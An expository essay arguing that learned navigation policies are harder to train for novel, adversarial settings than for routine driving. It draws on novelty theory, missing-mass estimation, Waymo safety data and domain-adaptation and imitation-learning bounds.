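# Why navigation in novel adversarial environments is harder to train for than routine navigation

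## What the argument says

Machine navigation means getting a vehicle, aircraft or robot from one place to another without a person steering it. Engineers once wrote the rules for this by hand. Now software learns many of them from experience, which can be recorded drives, simulated drives or the machine's own attempts. A policy is the learned rule that turns what the machine senses into its next action, and the training corpus is all the experience used to learn it.

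Every training corpus is finite. That may matter little on ordinary roads, where next month's traffic will look much like last month's, but it may matter a great deal where an adversary wants the machine to fail. Researchers in the US military have argued along these lines since at least 2018. Readers tend to conclude from their arguments either that navigation in new and hostile surroundings is harder to train for than routine navigation, or that nobody can train a machine for it at all. The second conclusion is much stronger and requires premises that the first does not.

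### A delivery vehicle and how it learns

A driverless vehicle carrying supplies from a depot to a building site twenty kilometres away has four jobs. It senses the road, other traffic and people with cameras, radar or laser scanners. It estimates its own position, usually by combining satellite signals with a map, a count of wheel turns and any visible landmarks. It plans both its route across town and its path around obstacles such as a parked van. It then carries out the plan by steering, braking and accelerating. Errors in one job affect the later ones, so a position estimate that is three metres off can put a wheel in the ditch even when the plan is sound.

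Engineers can train a policy for one of these jobs and write the rest by hand, or train a single policy to handle everything from sensor input to steering. Kott and Stump (2019) describe the second approach, usually called end-to-end learning, in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*.

Imitation learning is one of the two main ways to train a driving policy. It uses recordings that pair the sensor readings at each moment with what a human driver did, and adjusts the policy until its output matches the driver's. The recordings cover only situations the drivers encountered, so if they never slid off the road, the policy gets no examples of how to get back onto it.

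Reinforcement learning needs no driver, because the software tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) used small grid worlds in which a software agent had to reach a goal square. In one of them, the agent first had to fetch the yellow key to open a door. After five million steps of training, Balloch changed the rule so that only the blue key worked, which the agent could discover only by trying the door. Performance often fell sharply and then recovered as the agents went on learning, though not always to the old level. The agents had to keep trying in order to recover, and a delivery vehicle on a public road has only a limited chance to do that.

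### New, and hostile

The argument concerns environments that are both novel and adversarial. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) say that something is novel only in comparison with some experience or model. They use an example to show that the boundary is awkward to draw. A program's model of the world puts the maximum range of missiles at 50 km, and a missile flies 51 km. Strictly speaking that is new, but it probably doesn't change what the program should do, and they prefer not to spend effort on such cases.

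Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, turn the comparison into a formula. Let E be the record of every state of the world that the machine has met, and let D(w, w′) measure how much two states differ for the task at hand. A state w′ is novel when

min D(w, w′) > δ, with the minimum over all w in E.

This means even the most similar past state differs from the new one by more than a threshold δ. Whether a state counts as novel depends heavily on D and δ, which someone has to choose to suit the task.

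Boult and colleagues apply the same test separately to the world and to what the machine can observe of it, and the results can differ. If a bridge has rusted through since last month's delivery, the damage is new in the world, but the bridge may look the same to the cameras. The researchers call this imperceptible novelty, and the machine cannot react to it directly. An opponent has good reason to look for such conditions.

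The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) defined novelty slightly differently in *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), its call for bids for a research programme on the subject. There, novel situations are those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions" about agents, their environment or their interactions. For a policy learned from data, the implicit assumptions are mostly whatever held throughout the corpus, so the two definitions are close. Under both, novelty depends on coverage, which is the degree to which the corpus contains the conditions in which a machine is used, or conditions similar enough to learn from.

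Conditions are adversarial when an opponent chose them to make the policy fail, whether or not they are novel. Alexander Kott, of the US Army Research Laboratory, drew this line in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (2018), where he described the battlefield as an "intentionally hostile and not merely randomly dangerous world". Combining the two distinctions gives four cells, each with an example from the delivery run.

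| | Benign | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Morning queues on a ring road that the fleet has driven for years | A jammer that blocks satellite positioning at the same checkpoint every day, and did so while the fleet was recording its corpus |
| Novel | A flood has washed out part of the road, and no recorded trip includes a washout | Someone who has studied the vehicle paints a false road edge that leads into a ditch |

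Ordinary deliveries fall in the familiar and benign cell. Benign novelty here means novel conditions that nobody created to cause failure, such as the washout.

A storm is benign because no opponent causes it. Whether it is novel depends on the fleet. A November gale that vehicles in Bergen encounter every year may be entirely new to vehicles from Phoenix. An opponent can still make the situation adversarial by waiting for a storm and blocking the main road while it lasts.

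When a careless driver cuts across the vehicle's path, the mistake, unlike a malicious driver's move, is unrelated to the policy's weak points, and a large enough corpus will contain plenty of such mistakes. The classification scheme that Chadwick and colleagues use does not make this distinction. It separates new kinds of agent and new behaviour by other agents from changes that don't involve agents, but even that boundary is hard to maintain. Chadwick and colleagues define "events" as changes that do not result directly from any agent's action, yet their example is an enemy fighter jet that appears in the middle of a mission.

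A prankster who puts a traffic cone in front of the vehicle to see it stop is an opponent under the definition, even if the stakes are low. *RACER's finish line* (2026), DARPA's account of its off-road driving programme, uses a cluster of orange cones as an example of something that should make a driver slow down. Slowing down is the right response to roadworks, and the prankster exploits it. After a few hundred such pranks, the corpus will contain examples of the trick, which will then be familiar but still hostile.

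Daily jamming is the most useful of these cases because it shows that hostile conditions can be familiar. If the jammer runs every day and the training data includes it, engineers can train for it much as they train for fog. Unlike fog, however, jamming can change in response to the training. The operator can move the jammer to another junction once jamming at the first one stops working, and the condition is then no longer familiar.

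### The five premises

With these terms in place, the argument has five premises.

1. Routine use draws on roughly the same sources as the training corpus, so the conditions that the corpus misses are rare.
2. Beyond what the corpus covers, nothing guarantees that the policy is reliable.
3. An opponent seeks out what the corpus misses.
4. Nobody can list the opponent's options in advance, and the opponent goes on choosing after training ends.
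5. No known way of enlarging the corpus, or of generalising from it, closes the gap.

Premise 1 is close to what *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) describes as the fundamental assumption of machine learning, that training data represent the data a system meets after deployment. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that one delivery in 10,000 runs into something the corpus misses, and that the policy fails on half of those deliveries and on one in 100,000 of the others. Overall, it fails about 6 times in 100,000. If an opponent then stages one of the failure-prone conditions on every tenth delivery, with the same even chance of failure, the failure rate rises to about 5 in 100, more than 800 times the old figure. The policy still has the same weak points, and the opponent has changed only how often the vehicle meets them, which is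 all that premise 3 means.

Premise 2 concerns only guarantees, and a policy may still do well outside its corpus. Boult and colleagues give an example using a standard test problem, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They took a controller that was near-optimal for one set of physical conditions and tried it in others without letting it adapt. Reasonable changes to gravity or to the length of the pole did no harm. A steady sideways force on the cart did, and the harm grew with the force. Once the force exceeded the controller's own push, the pole fell whatever the controller did. An opponent can also cause a failure that no amount of training would prevent, for example by blowing up the only bridge on a delivery route.

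Most new conditions do no damage, which matters a lot when they arise by chance. This is less reassuring in a hostile environment, because an opponent chooses the conditions and needs to find only one that does damage and that he can repeat.

A simulated mission in the paper by Chadwick and colleagues shows what can happen when a program meets a condition its training did not cover. The program directs a fighter jet against an ammunition store near two missile launchers, whose range has always been the same. When the range increases, the program does not detect the change. It keeps sending aircraft without replanning the course, and loses them. Chadwick and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a measured result. The enemy in it has only bought better missiles, whereas Premise 3 requires an opponent who finds out what this particular policy cannot handle.

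Premise 4 rests partly on logic. Boult and colleagues contend that any theory that generates novelties from a set of building blocks must be incomplete, because the blocks and the permitted changes to them make up a closed world. In the missile example, Chadwick and colleagues proposed creating test cases by drawing missile ranges from normal distributions centred on 50, 55 and 60 km, for easy, medium and hard versions. That may be good practice, but it can only produce missiles with different ranges, and an enemy might send a decoy. The cases the method leaves out do not necessarily cause serious harm. Some may be harmless, and a policy may cope with others because they resemble cases the method includes.

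Evidence on premise 5 is mixed. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* found that a leading method for learning continually after deployment was somewhat disappointing and required far too many resources to run, and it describes efficient learning of this kind as an open problem. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of software agents that carry out tasks at a computer terminal, found that novel conditions cut performance substantially but that training with added novelty improved it. That study did not test road navigation, and no adversary created the novelty. Still, so far it looks safe to claim only that training does not close the gap, not that it fails to narrow it.

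### Harder, or impossible

The conclusion that novel adversarial navigation is harder to train for than routine navigation rests mainly on premises 1 to 3. If situations the training corpus doesn't cover are rare in routine use, if some of them cause failures, and if an opponent can find those and bring them about, then a system trained on that corpus will be less reliable against the opponent. Engineers will have to do more work to restore the reliability it has in routine use. This would be true even if they had a complete list of the opponent's options, since training against each one takes work. Premise 4 adds to that work, but the comparison holds without it.

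The conclusion that nobody can train for such navigation requires premises 2 to 5, with a stronger version of premise 5. The current wording, "no known way", supports only the conclusion that nobody can do it at present. Proving impossibility also requires a reason why no future method could work and a standard of success. A policy that completes nine out of ten deliveries against a determined enemy fails if the standard is certainty, but it might still be very useful in practice. Premise 1 is not needed, because it concerns only routine navigation.

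### Who has made the argument

In a 2018 interview with C4ISRNET, a military technology news outlet, Kott attributed machine learning's successes to plentiful "good clean, nice data", such as a million pictures of cats and a million of dogs. "That is not going to happen on the battlefield," he said. He saw "no reliable solutions" for retraining in changing surroundings. The article names resupply among the first uses for battlefield robots.

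Kott also argues in his papers that friend and enemy keep changing their tactics, so a machine has to learn from very few examples, some of which may be deliberate deceptions. This is a problem for any proposal to let the machine learn on the job, because the enemy then supplies some of the training data. Still, he and Stump described domain adaptation, a family of techniques for carrying a model over to new conditions, as a promising way to keep models from benign environments useful in battle.

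In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), Ted Senator, who managed the SAIL-ON programme, contrasted military ground systems with driverless cars. He said self-driving technology was maturing thanks to data from tens of millions of autonomous miles, including rare events, in well-defined environments with known rules of the road. He said "it wouldn't be practical to try to generate a similar data set" for military ground systems, which travel off-road in hostile environments and constantly meet novel conditions.

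The argument is that training for navigation in novel adversarial environments is harder than training for routine navigation, and it combines three difficulties: rough terrain, unfamiliar surroundings and an adversary. Rough ground is hard to drive on even when it is familiar and nobody is hostile. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that DARPA attributes off-road military driving's lag behind road driving to complex terrain and the need for speed, neither of which involves an enemy. DARPA's announcement also lists an adversary's surprise moves alongside changing weather and unfamiliar terrain.

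A later paper that Senator co-wrote, *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the stronger conclusion. It describes collecting and retraining on large amounts of data in novel situations as "costly, if not impossible", a phrase that covers both conclusions. But it also reports that some agents in the SAIL-ON trials withstood novelty without adapting, because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed.

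Retraining has become faster since 2019. Stuart Young, who manages RACER, DARPA's off-road programme, says that retraining a driving model for new terrain used to take weeks and now takes a day. In November 2025, soldiers used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a live exercise against other troops. DARPA gives no failure rates from the exercise and does not report whether the opposing troops tried to mislead the vehicles, so this evidence addresses Senator's point about retraining but neither strengthens nor weakens premise 3.

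## Why a finite training set can be enough for routine navigation

Premise 1 is that routine use draws on roughly the same sources as the training corpus. Learning theorists usually make the stricter assumption that every trip, in training or afterwards, is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, which lists every kind of situation and each kind's share of trips. Real trips aren't fully independent, since one snowy morning affects every vehicle in town, but the stricter assumption lets us calculate how much a finite corpus leaves uncovered.

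### Common failures go first

Suppose that situations of kind i make up a share pᵢ of trips, and that the policy fails on a share eᵢ of those. Then

overall failure rate = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

Each weakness adds to the failure rate in proportion to how often it comes up. Suppose a delivery vehicle meets a double-parked lorry on one trip in 50 and fails on half of those trips. It meets a loose horse on one trip in two million and fails every time. Lorries then cause one failure per 100 trips, and horses cause one per two million. Engineers who fix the lorry problem can ignore horses and still remove nearly all the failures.

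As a corpus of recorded trips grows, it tends to cover the most common hazards first, without anyone planning it. If a hazard occurs on a share p of trips, it will appear about np times in n recorded trips, and the chance that it never appears is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. A corpus of 10,000 trips will include about 200 double-parked lorries and almost certainly no horse. A hazard that occurs once in 1,000 trips has only about one chance in 22,000 of being absent from that corpus. Any hazard still missing is probably rare, so it is unlikely to occur on the next trip.

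The same assumption lets engineers check the result by holding m trips out of training and counting the policy's failures on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the failure rate on those trips has at least a 95 percent chance of being within √(ln 40 / (2m)) of the true rate. For 100,000 trips, that margin is 0.43 percentage points, which is far too coarse for measuring the rate of fatal crashes even when the assumption holds. The inequality doesn't apply to later trips from a different distribution, which is why, under premise 2, there is no guarantee beyond the corpus.

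### Estimating what the corpus has missed

Statisticians call the total share of unseen kinds the missing mass. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) describes it as the probability of discovering a new type at the next draw. Estimating it sounds impossible, because it concerns things that nobody has recorded, but Alan Turing and Irving Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), and the standard estimate bears their names:

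missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases)

The Good–Turing estimate works because a trip removed from the corpus is in almost the same position as the next trip. A removed trip would be new to the remaining corpus if its kind occurred exactly once. The share of such trips is exactly the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trip will be of a new kind.

Suppose a fleet has completed a million trips, and each trip is classified by the most unusual thing that happened on it. If 200 kinds of hazard appear exactly once, the estimate is 200 / 1,000,000 = 0.0002, so about one trip in 5,000 will involve a new kind of hazard. If the policy fails on half of those trips, they add one failure per 10,000 trips. We can't tell from the estimate what the new hazards will be or how much harm they will do.

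The estimate can also be wrong. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.6/n. For a million trips, that means a typical error of up to 0.0008, four times the estimate. This worst case covers every possible population, including ones where new kinds turn up constantly, so the error for the imaginary fleet is likely to be much smaller. Still, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), the ratio of the estimate to the true value converges only under assumptions about how the frequencies of rare kinds tail off. A power law is sufficient. Under some power laws, the missing mass shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of trips, so halving it takes four times as many trips.

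The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. A wheelbarrow in the road could be counted as a new hazard or as another obstacle, and finer sorting produces more kinds that appear only once. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces kinds with distances. Its version of the estimate is the share of cases that have no other case within a chosen distance. That suits driving better, because a policy can often cope with a situation that resembles one in its corpus. But someone has to choose the distance, as with the threshold δ in Boult and colleagues' definition of novelty.

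### Rare events are costly without an enemy

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died on the roads, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless car has exactly that rate, so that its chance of a fatal crash in any one mile is p = 0.0000000109. The chance that it covers n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher, n has to be large enough for that chance to fall to 5 percent:

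(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 / p ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study, gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever engineers change the policy.

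Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rarity makes failures harder to learn from as well as harder to measure. Training changes a policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would adjust the parameters, and averages the adjustments. If one example in a million involves danger, most batches contain none, and the average is mostly noise with respect to danger.

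Liu and Feng turn this into a theorem. Let ρ be the share of examples that are safety-critical. They assume that the nudges from ordinary examples average out to zero, and that those nudges are typically as large as the ones from critical examples. Then

variance of the average over all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance when only critical examples count

The rarity r is defined by 1/ρ = 10ʳ, where ρ is the fraction of examples that are critical. If one example in a million is critical, r is 6 and plain averaging has at least a million times the variance of the cleaner estimate. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so plain averaging would need at least a million times as many to match the cleaner estimate.

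Liu and Feng say their second assumption fits best at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. Once the policy handles ordinary driving well, ordinary examples should produce smaller updates and less noise. The figure of a million is therefore better read as a reason to avoid indiscriminate data collection than as a fixed requirement for every training run.

As a policy gets safer, however, it has fewer close calls, so each further mile contains less of what it still needs to learn. Liu and Feng report that common methods for rebalancing training data can handle ratios of common to rare examples of up to about 1,000 to one, while the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one. They suggest training mainly on rare events, building models that generalise better, and preventing dangerous situations, for example with sensors built into the road. As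 evidence that better generalisation is possible, they note that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours.

### What more driving buys

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has measured how quickly a driving model improves with scale. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025) describes 84 models trained to predict eleven seconds of traffic from the preceding five. The study used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, cut into 59.8 million segments of about 30 seconds. Because each model predicts the movements of several road users at once, it is also useful for planning the car's own path.

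The researchers then asked how best to spend a given amount of computation C. The best number of parameters N and the best number of training examples D grew as

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computation, the best driving model is about 4.3 times larger and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. These models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models trained with the same computation. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving models need so much data for their size partly because most driving data shows uninteresting behaviour such as going straight. Liu and Feng make a similar complaint.

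Prediction error fell steadily as computation grew. A low prediction error doesn't guarantee good driving, because a policy that controls a car affects which situations it meets next and can end up in ones that no safety driver encountered. The researchers therefore adapted the models to follow a route and tested them in 30-second simulated drives. They counted a drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also fell with computation, which suggests that collecting more of the same kind of data helps with routine driving.

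It is less clear how far scaling helps. The error curve fits better with a constant added, which represents error that further scaling would not remove. Some of this error may come from real unpredictability in what other people do, but Baniodeh and colleagues think limited data, overlapping examples and simplified scene descriptions are more likely causes. They also warn that their experiments span too narrow a range of computation to establish a power law for simulated failures. All their training data came from Waymo's driving, so the curves show progress within a familiar distribution.

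Coverage is somewhat easier to achieve because models can learn from the movements of other road users as well as from demonstrations. Models trained only on those movements still learned to predict the Waymo car, and ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations. Waymo's own vehicles made the observations, however, so the result may not carry over to footage from elsewhere.

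### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo says its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares all their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
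| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The improvement is much larger for intersection crashes than for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with a benchmark prediction of 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 88 and 169.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. Waymo also corrects the human injury figure, assuming that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74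 percent. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to the airbag and serious-injury figures.

Researchers have also published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles, and Waymo's summary of their paper lists reductions of 92 percent for crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent for injury crashes at intersections. As the fleet grew, Waymo reported the same overall reduction in injury crashes, 82 percent, at about 170 million miles and at 271 million.

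All of those figures come from the company or its staff. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026, covering 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure. In Austin, Waymo had 4 percent more crashes than human drivers, so the results varied somewhat between cities.

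Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't pass their test because it combines many versions of the software and includes at least one fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo taxi, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit them. The crash is little evidence about the taxi's driving, but the test requires zero deaths, regardless of who is to blame. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

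The comparison has other limits. The five cities get no significant snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the taxis use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The taxis also drive some miles without passengers, so there is one fewer person who might get hurt, but this can't explain much of the gap, since airbag crashes fall just as sharply.

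Critics also object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so a modern car with automatic emergency braking would compare well whatever software it ran (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its taxis had 90 percent fewer injury claims than cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. That comparison largely addresses the objection about old cars, but it doesn't account for distracted drivers.

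Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, worries instead that summary figures can work as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Infobae counts 797 collisions in six months of Waymo's reports to the federal government, which requires companies to report any physical contact. Many are trivial. In about two-fifths of all the collisions Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. Koopman's point about traffic jams is harder to dismiss, because a taxi that stops and blocks a junction, as some did during a power cut in San Francisco, doesn't raise the crash rate unless somebody hits it.

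The most important qualification to premise 1 is that a Waymo car in a difficult or rare situation can ask a remote human for more information about its surroundings. The crash figures therefore describe a policy with human help available in the situations that its training corpus is most likely to cover badly. They are strong evidence that the whole service handles routine driving well, but weaker evidence that the policy would do so alone.

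### Roads are open-ended too

Someone might object that this success can't depend on coverage, because nobody can list everything that happens on a public road either. Mattresses fall off lorries, and people invent new kinds of scooter. If Waymo's taxis can still navigate these roads, an open-ended list of conditions may not be a great obstacle anywhere.

A finite training set can be enough for routine navigation even though no corpus contains every road hazard. The failure rate depends on how often the missing hazards occur, which the Good–Turing estimate approximates. On ordinary roads, nobody is trying to make them more frequent. Loose horses don't become more common because a fleet handles them badly. If one trip in 5,000 met a new hazard last month, about the same share probably will this month, and an operator can plan around that.

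A large fleet also encounters rare events often enough to train on them. Waymo's taxis covered about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. A person drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime, according to Infobae. At those rates, an event that a human driver encounters once in a lifetime happens to the fleet more than four times a week. Developers can add each occurrence to the training set, and the hazard, unlike an opponent, will not change in response.

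The frequency of different situations does shift on ordinary roads, when winter comes or when a company opens in a new city. But an operator who finds a gap in the training data can usually keep vehicles away from the situations it is missing until the data covers them, and this is a large part of what makes routine navigation manageable. In May 2026, for example, Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere, saying it needed to improve how its cars dealt with construction sites.

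## What happens when the surroundings are new but nobody is hostile

Waymo could keep its taxis off the freeway until they handled construction sites better, but a vehicle carrying supplies to a flooded town may have to leave on the day of the flood. Premise 2, that nothing guarantees a policy's reliability beyond what its corpus covers, applies to trips like this one. Nobody is hostile here, so any extra failures come either from novelty or from the water, which would make driving harder for anyone.

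### Appearance, dynamics and layout

New surroundings can differ from familiar ones in appearance, dynamics (how the vehicle responds to commands) or layout. Resurfacing a grey road in red changes only its appearance. A load of wet sand changes the dynamics by lengthening the braking distance. Moving the gate of a builder's yard changes the layout. Many real changes combine these. Snow, for instance, whitens the road, makes it slippery and hides the kerb.

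On the red road, the right action at every point is the same as before, and the policy only has to recognise the road. At the new gate, it has to steer somewhere new, but the old rule of aiming for the gap and avoiding the posts still works. The wet sand is harder because the camera may show exactly the same view as yesterday although the vehicle now has to brake earlier. No policy that relies on the camera alone can be right on both days, so the policy needs another measurement, such as the weight on the axles.

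The difficulty also depends on how much of the change the corpus covers. In an ordinary distribution shift, conditions from the corpus become more or less frequent. Suppose 1 percent of the trips in a large corpus were snowy, and the policy fails on one in 50 snowy trips and one in 1,000 others. If the vehicle moves to a town where 30 percent of trips are snowy, its failure rate rises from about 12 to 67 in 10,000. Engineers can calculate this before the move because the corpus contains enough snowy trips to measure how often the policy fails on them. They can also give those trips more weight in training.

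Support shift is the extreme case, in which conditions met in use never or almost never occur in training. If the training data contains no snow, engineers have no failure rate for snow to put into the calculation and no snowy trips to reweight. The policy's record on dry roads gives little indication of whether it will drive well on snow or slide off the road.

### A ceiling on the error rate

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a learned rule can do after a distribution shift. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, such as images of clear roads and images of blocked ones. Let H be the set of all rules that the software could have learned. For every rule h in H,

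error in use ≤ error in training conditions + distance + λ

The error in training conditions is how often h is wrong about images from the same source as the corpus. Engineers can estimate it from trips they held out of training.

Any two rules in H disagree at one rate in training conditions and at another, possibly equal, rate in use. The distance is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. The distance matters because training can't separate two rules that agree on every image in the corpus, even if they disagree constantly in the new place.

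λ is the error of the best single rule for both settings. For each rule in H, add its error in training conditions to its error in use; λ is the smallest total. Suppose a policy has to drive in both Britain and France and can't see which country it is in. λ is then large, because the same view of an empty road calls for the left side in one country and the right side in the other. In such cases, as Ben-David and colleagues say, there is no hope of finding a good rule for the new setting by training only in the old one.

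The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. In use, h is wrong only if h* is wrong or h disagrees with h*. The rate of disagreement in use exceeds the rate in training conditions by at most the distance. In training conditions, h and h* disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. So h's error in use is at most its error in training conditions, plus the distance, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors in training conditions and in use.

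If the error in training conditions is 1 percent, the distance is 0.2 and λ is 0.02, the error in use is at most 23 percent. Engineers can estimate the distance without any correct answers from the new place. They collect images there and train a second classifier to tell them from the training images. The better it does this, the greater the distance. Ben-David and colleagues add a margin for the finite number of images and acknowledge that finding the best such classifier usually takes too much computation, so engineers approximate it. Estimating λ does require correct answers from the new place, so before deployment engineers can usually only assume that it is small.

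An error rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the bound is uninformative once its terms add up to 1. Support shift can easily cause this. Suppose every road in the corpus is dry and every road in the new town has puddles. One rule in H treats puddles as holes that block the road, and another ignores them. The two rules agree on every dry road and disagree on every wet one, so the distance is 1, its maximum. The bound then allows any error rate, even if the policy is perfect in training conditions and λ is zero.

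The software may still happen to have learned to ignore puddles, in which case it makes no mistakes in the new town. The bound also has to cover the case where it learned a rule that fails there. Large neural networks can represent so many rules that the distance may be close to its maximum even after a modest change, yet many of these networks still work. Premise 2 is therefore right about guarantees of this kind, but the lack of a useful guarantee doesn't mean the software will fail.

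Tian (2024) gives a variant of the bound in lecture slides, with separate terms for a change in the mix of inputs, a change in the right answers, and the error due to learning from a limited number of examples. Only the last term shrinks as the corpus grows. Ten times as many recordings of dry roads would make the policy better on dry roads but leave the other two terms for the new town unchanged.

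### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

When a driving policy steers too far left, its next image comes from a position that human drivers may never have recorded. An image classifier's mistakes, by contrast, don't affect which image it gets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a policy's influence on its future inputs violates the assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution.

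They showed that the cost can grow with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the task. Suppose an imitating policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations that the human driver also met, and a trip has T steps. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake, which spoils all the remaining steps. The expected number of bad steps is then about

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

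A policy that makes one error in 10,000 steps and never recovers will average about 50 bad steps on a trip of 1,000 steps. If it recovered from each mistake at once, it would average 0.1. Doubling the length of the trip doubles the number of bad steps for the policy that recovers and quadruples it for the one that doesn't. A vehicle's own errors can therefore take it into unfamiliar conditions even on a road that its training data covers thoroughly. New surroundings make this worse by raising the error rate.

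Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several episodes of interaction, so that the corpus could include situations the policy's own actions led to. Later theoretical work found the problem milder in some settings and worse in others. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reviews work on discrete actions, such as a choice between left, right and straight on. With discrete actions, a training method that heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's choice can remove the effect of the horizon in some cases. But that result requires the policy to match the expert very closely, and a policy can't exactly reproduce a continuous action such as a steering angle.

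For continuous actions like steering, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in stable systems, where the effect of a small disturbance fades by itself. They construct two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own world steady but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't determine from the demonstrations which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but the learner has to imitate the expert, and any smooth, deterministic way of doing so destabilises one of the worlds.

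They also simulated a system of this kind. A policy that simply copied the expert's actions drifted further and further off. In the long run, random actions and no action at all both did better than every learned policy they tried. They had built the system to be difficult, so the experiment shows that such failures can happen, not that they are common.

The proof does not apply to some current methods. One is action chunking, where the policy commits to several actions at a time. In the simulation, executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error. Another is the diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plan, so it can produce several different plans for the same view. Plain copying also works if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough. For example, demonstrations by drivers who wander a little within their lane and correct themselves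 are more useful than those by drivers who hold a perfect line.

The proof also assumes that the learner does not know how its actions affect the world. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner with this knowledge could avoid the problem, though perhaps only with an impractical amount of computation. Compounding error is therefore mainly an objection to learning from recordings alone, and a weaker one to training in which the policy acts and learns from the results.

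### A fallback that training never rewards

Reinforcement learning lets the policy act, but it has its own difficulty with new places. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains it with an imaginary robot zookeeper that has to find the otters to feed them. The robot can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are.

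The robot trains in a limited number of zoos, and with enough practice it learns to read all their maps perfectly. In training, using the map therefore always works better than looking through the windows, so standard reinforcement learning teaches the robot to stop looking. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95 percent of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, but training never rewarded that.

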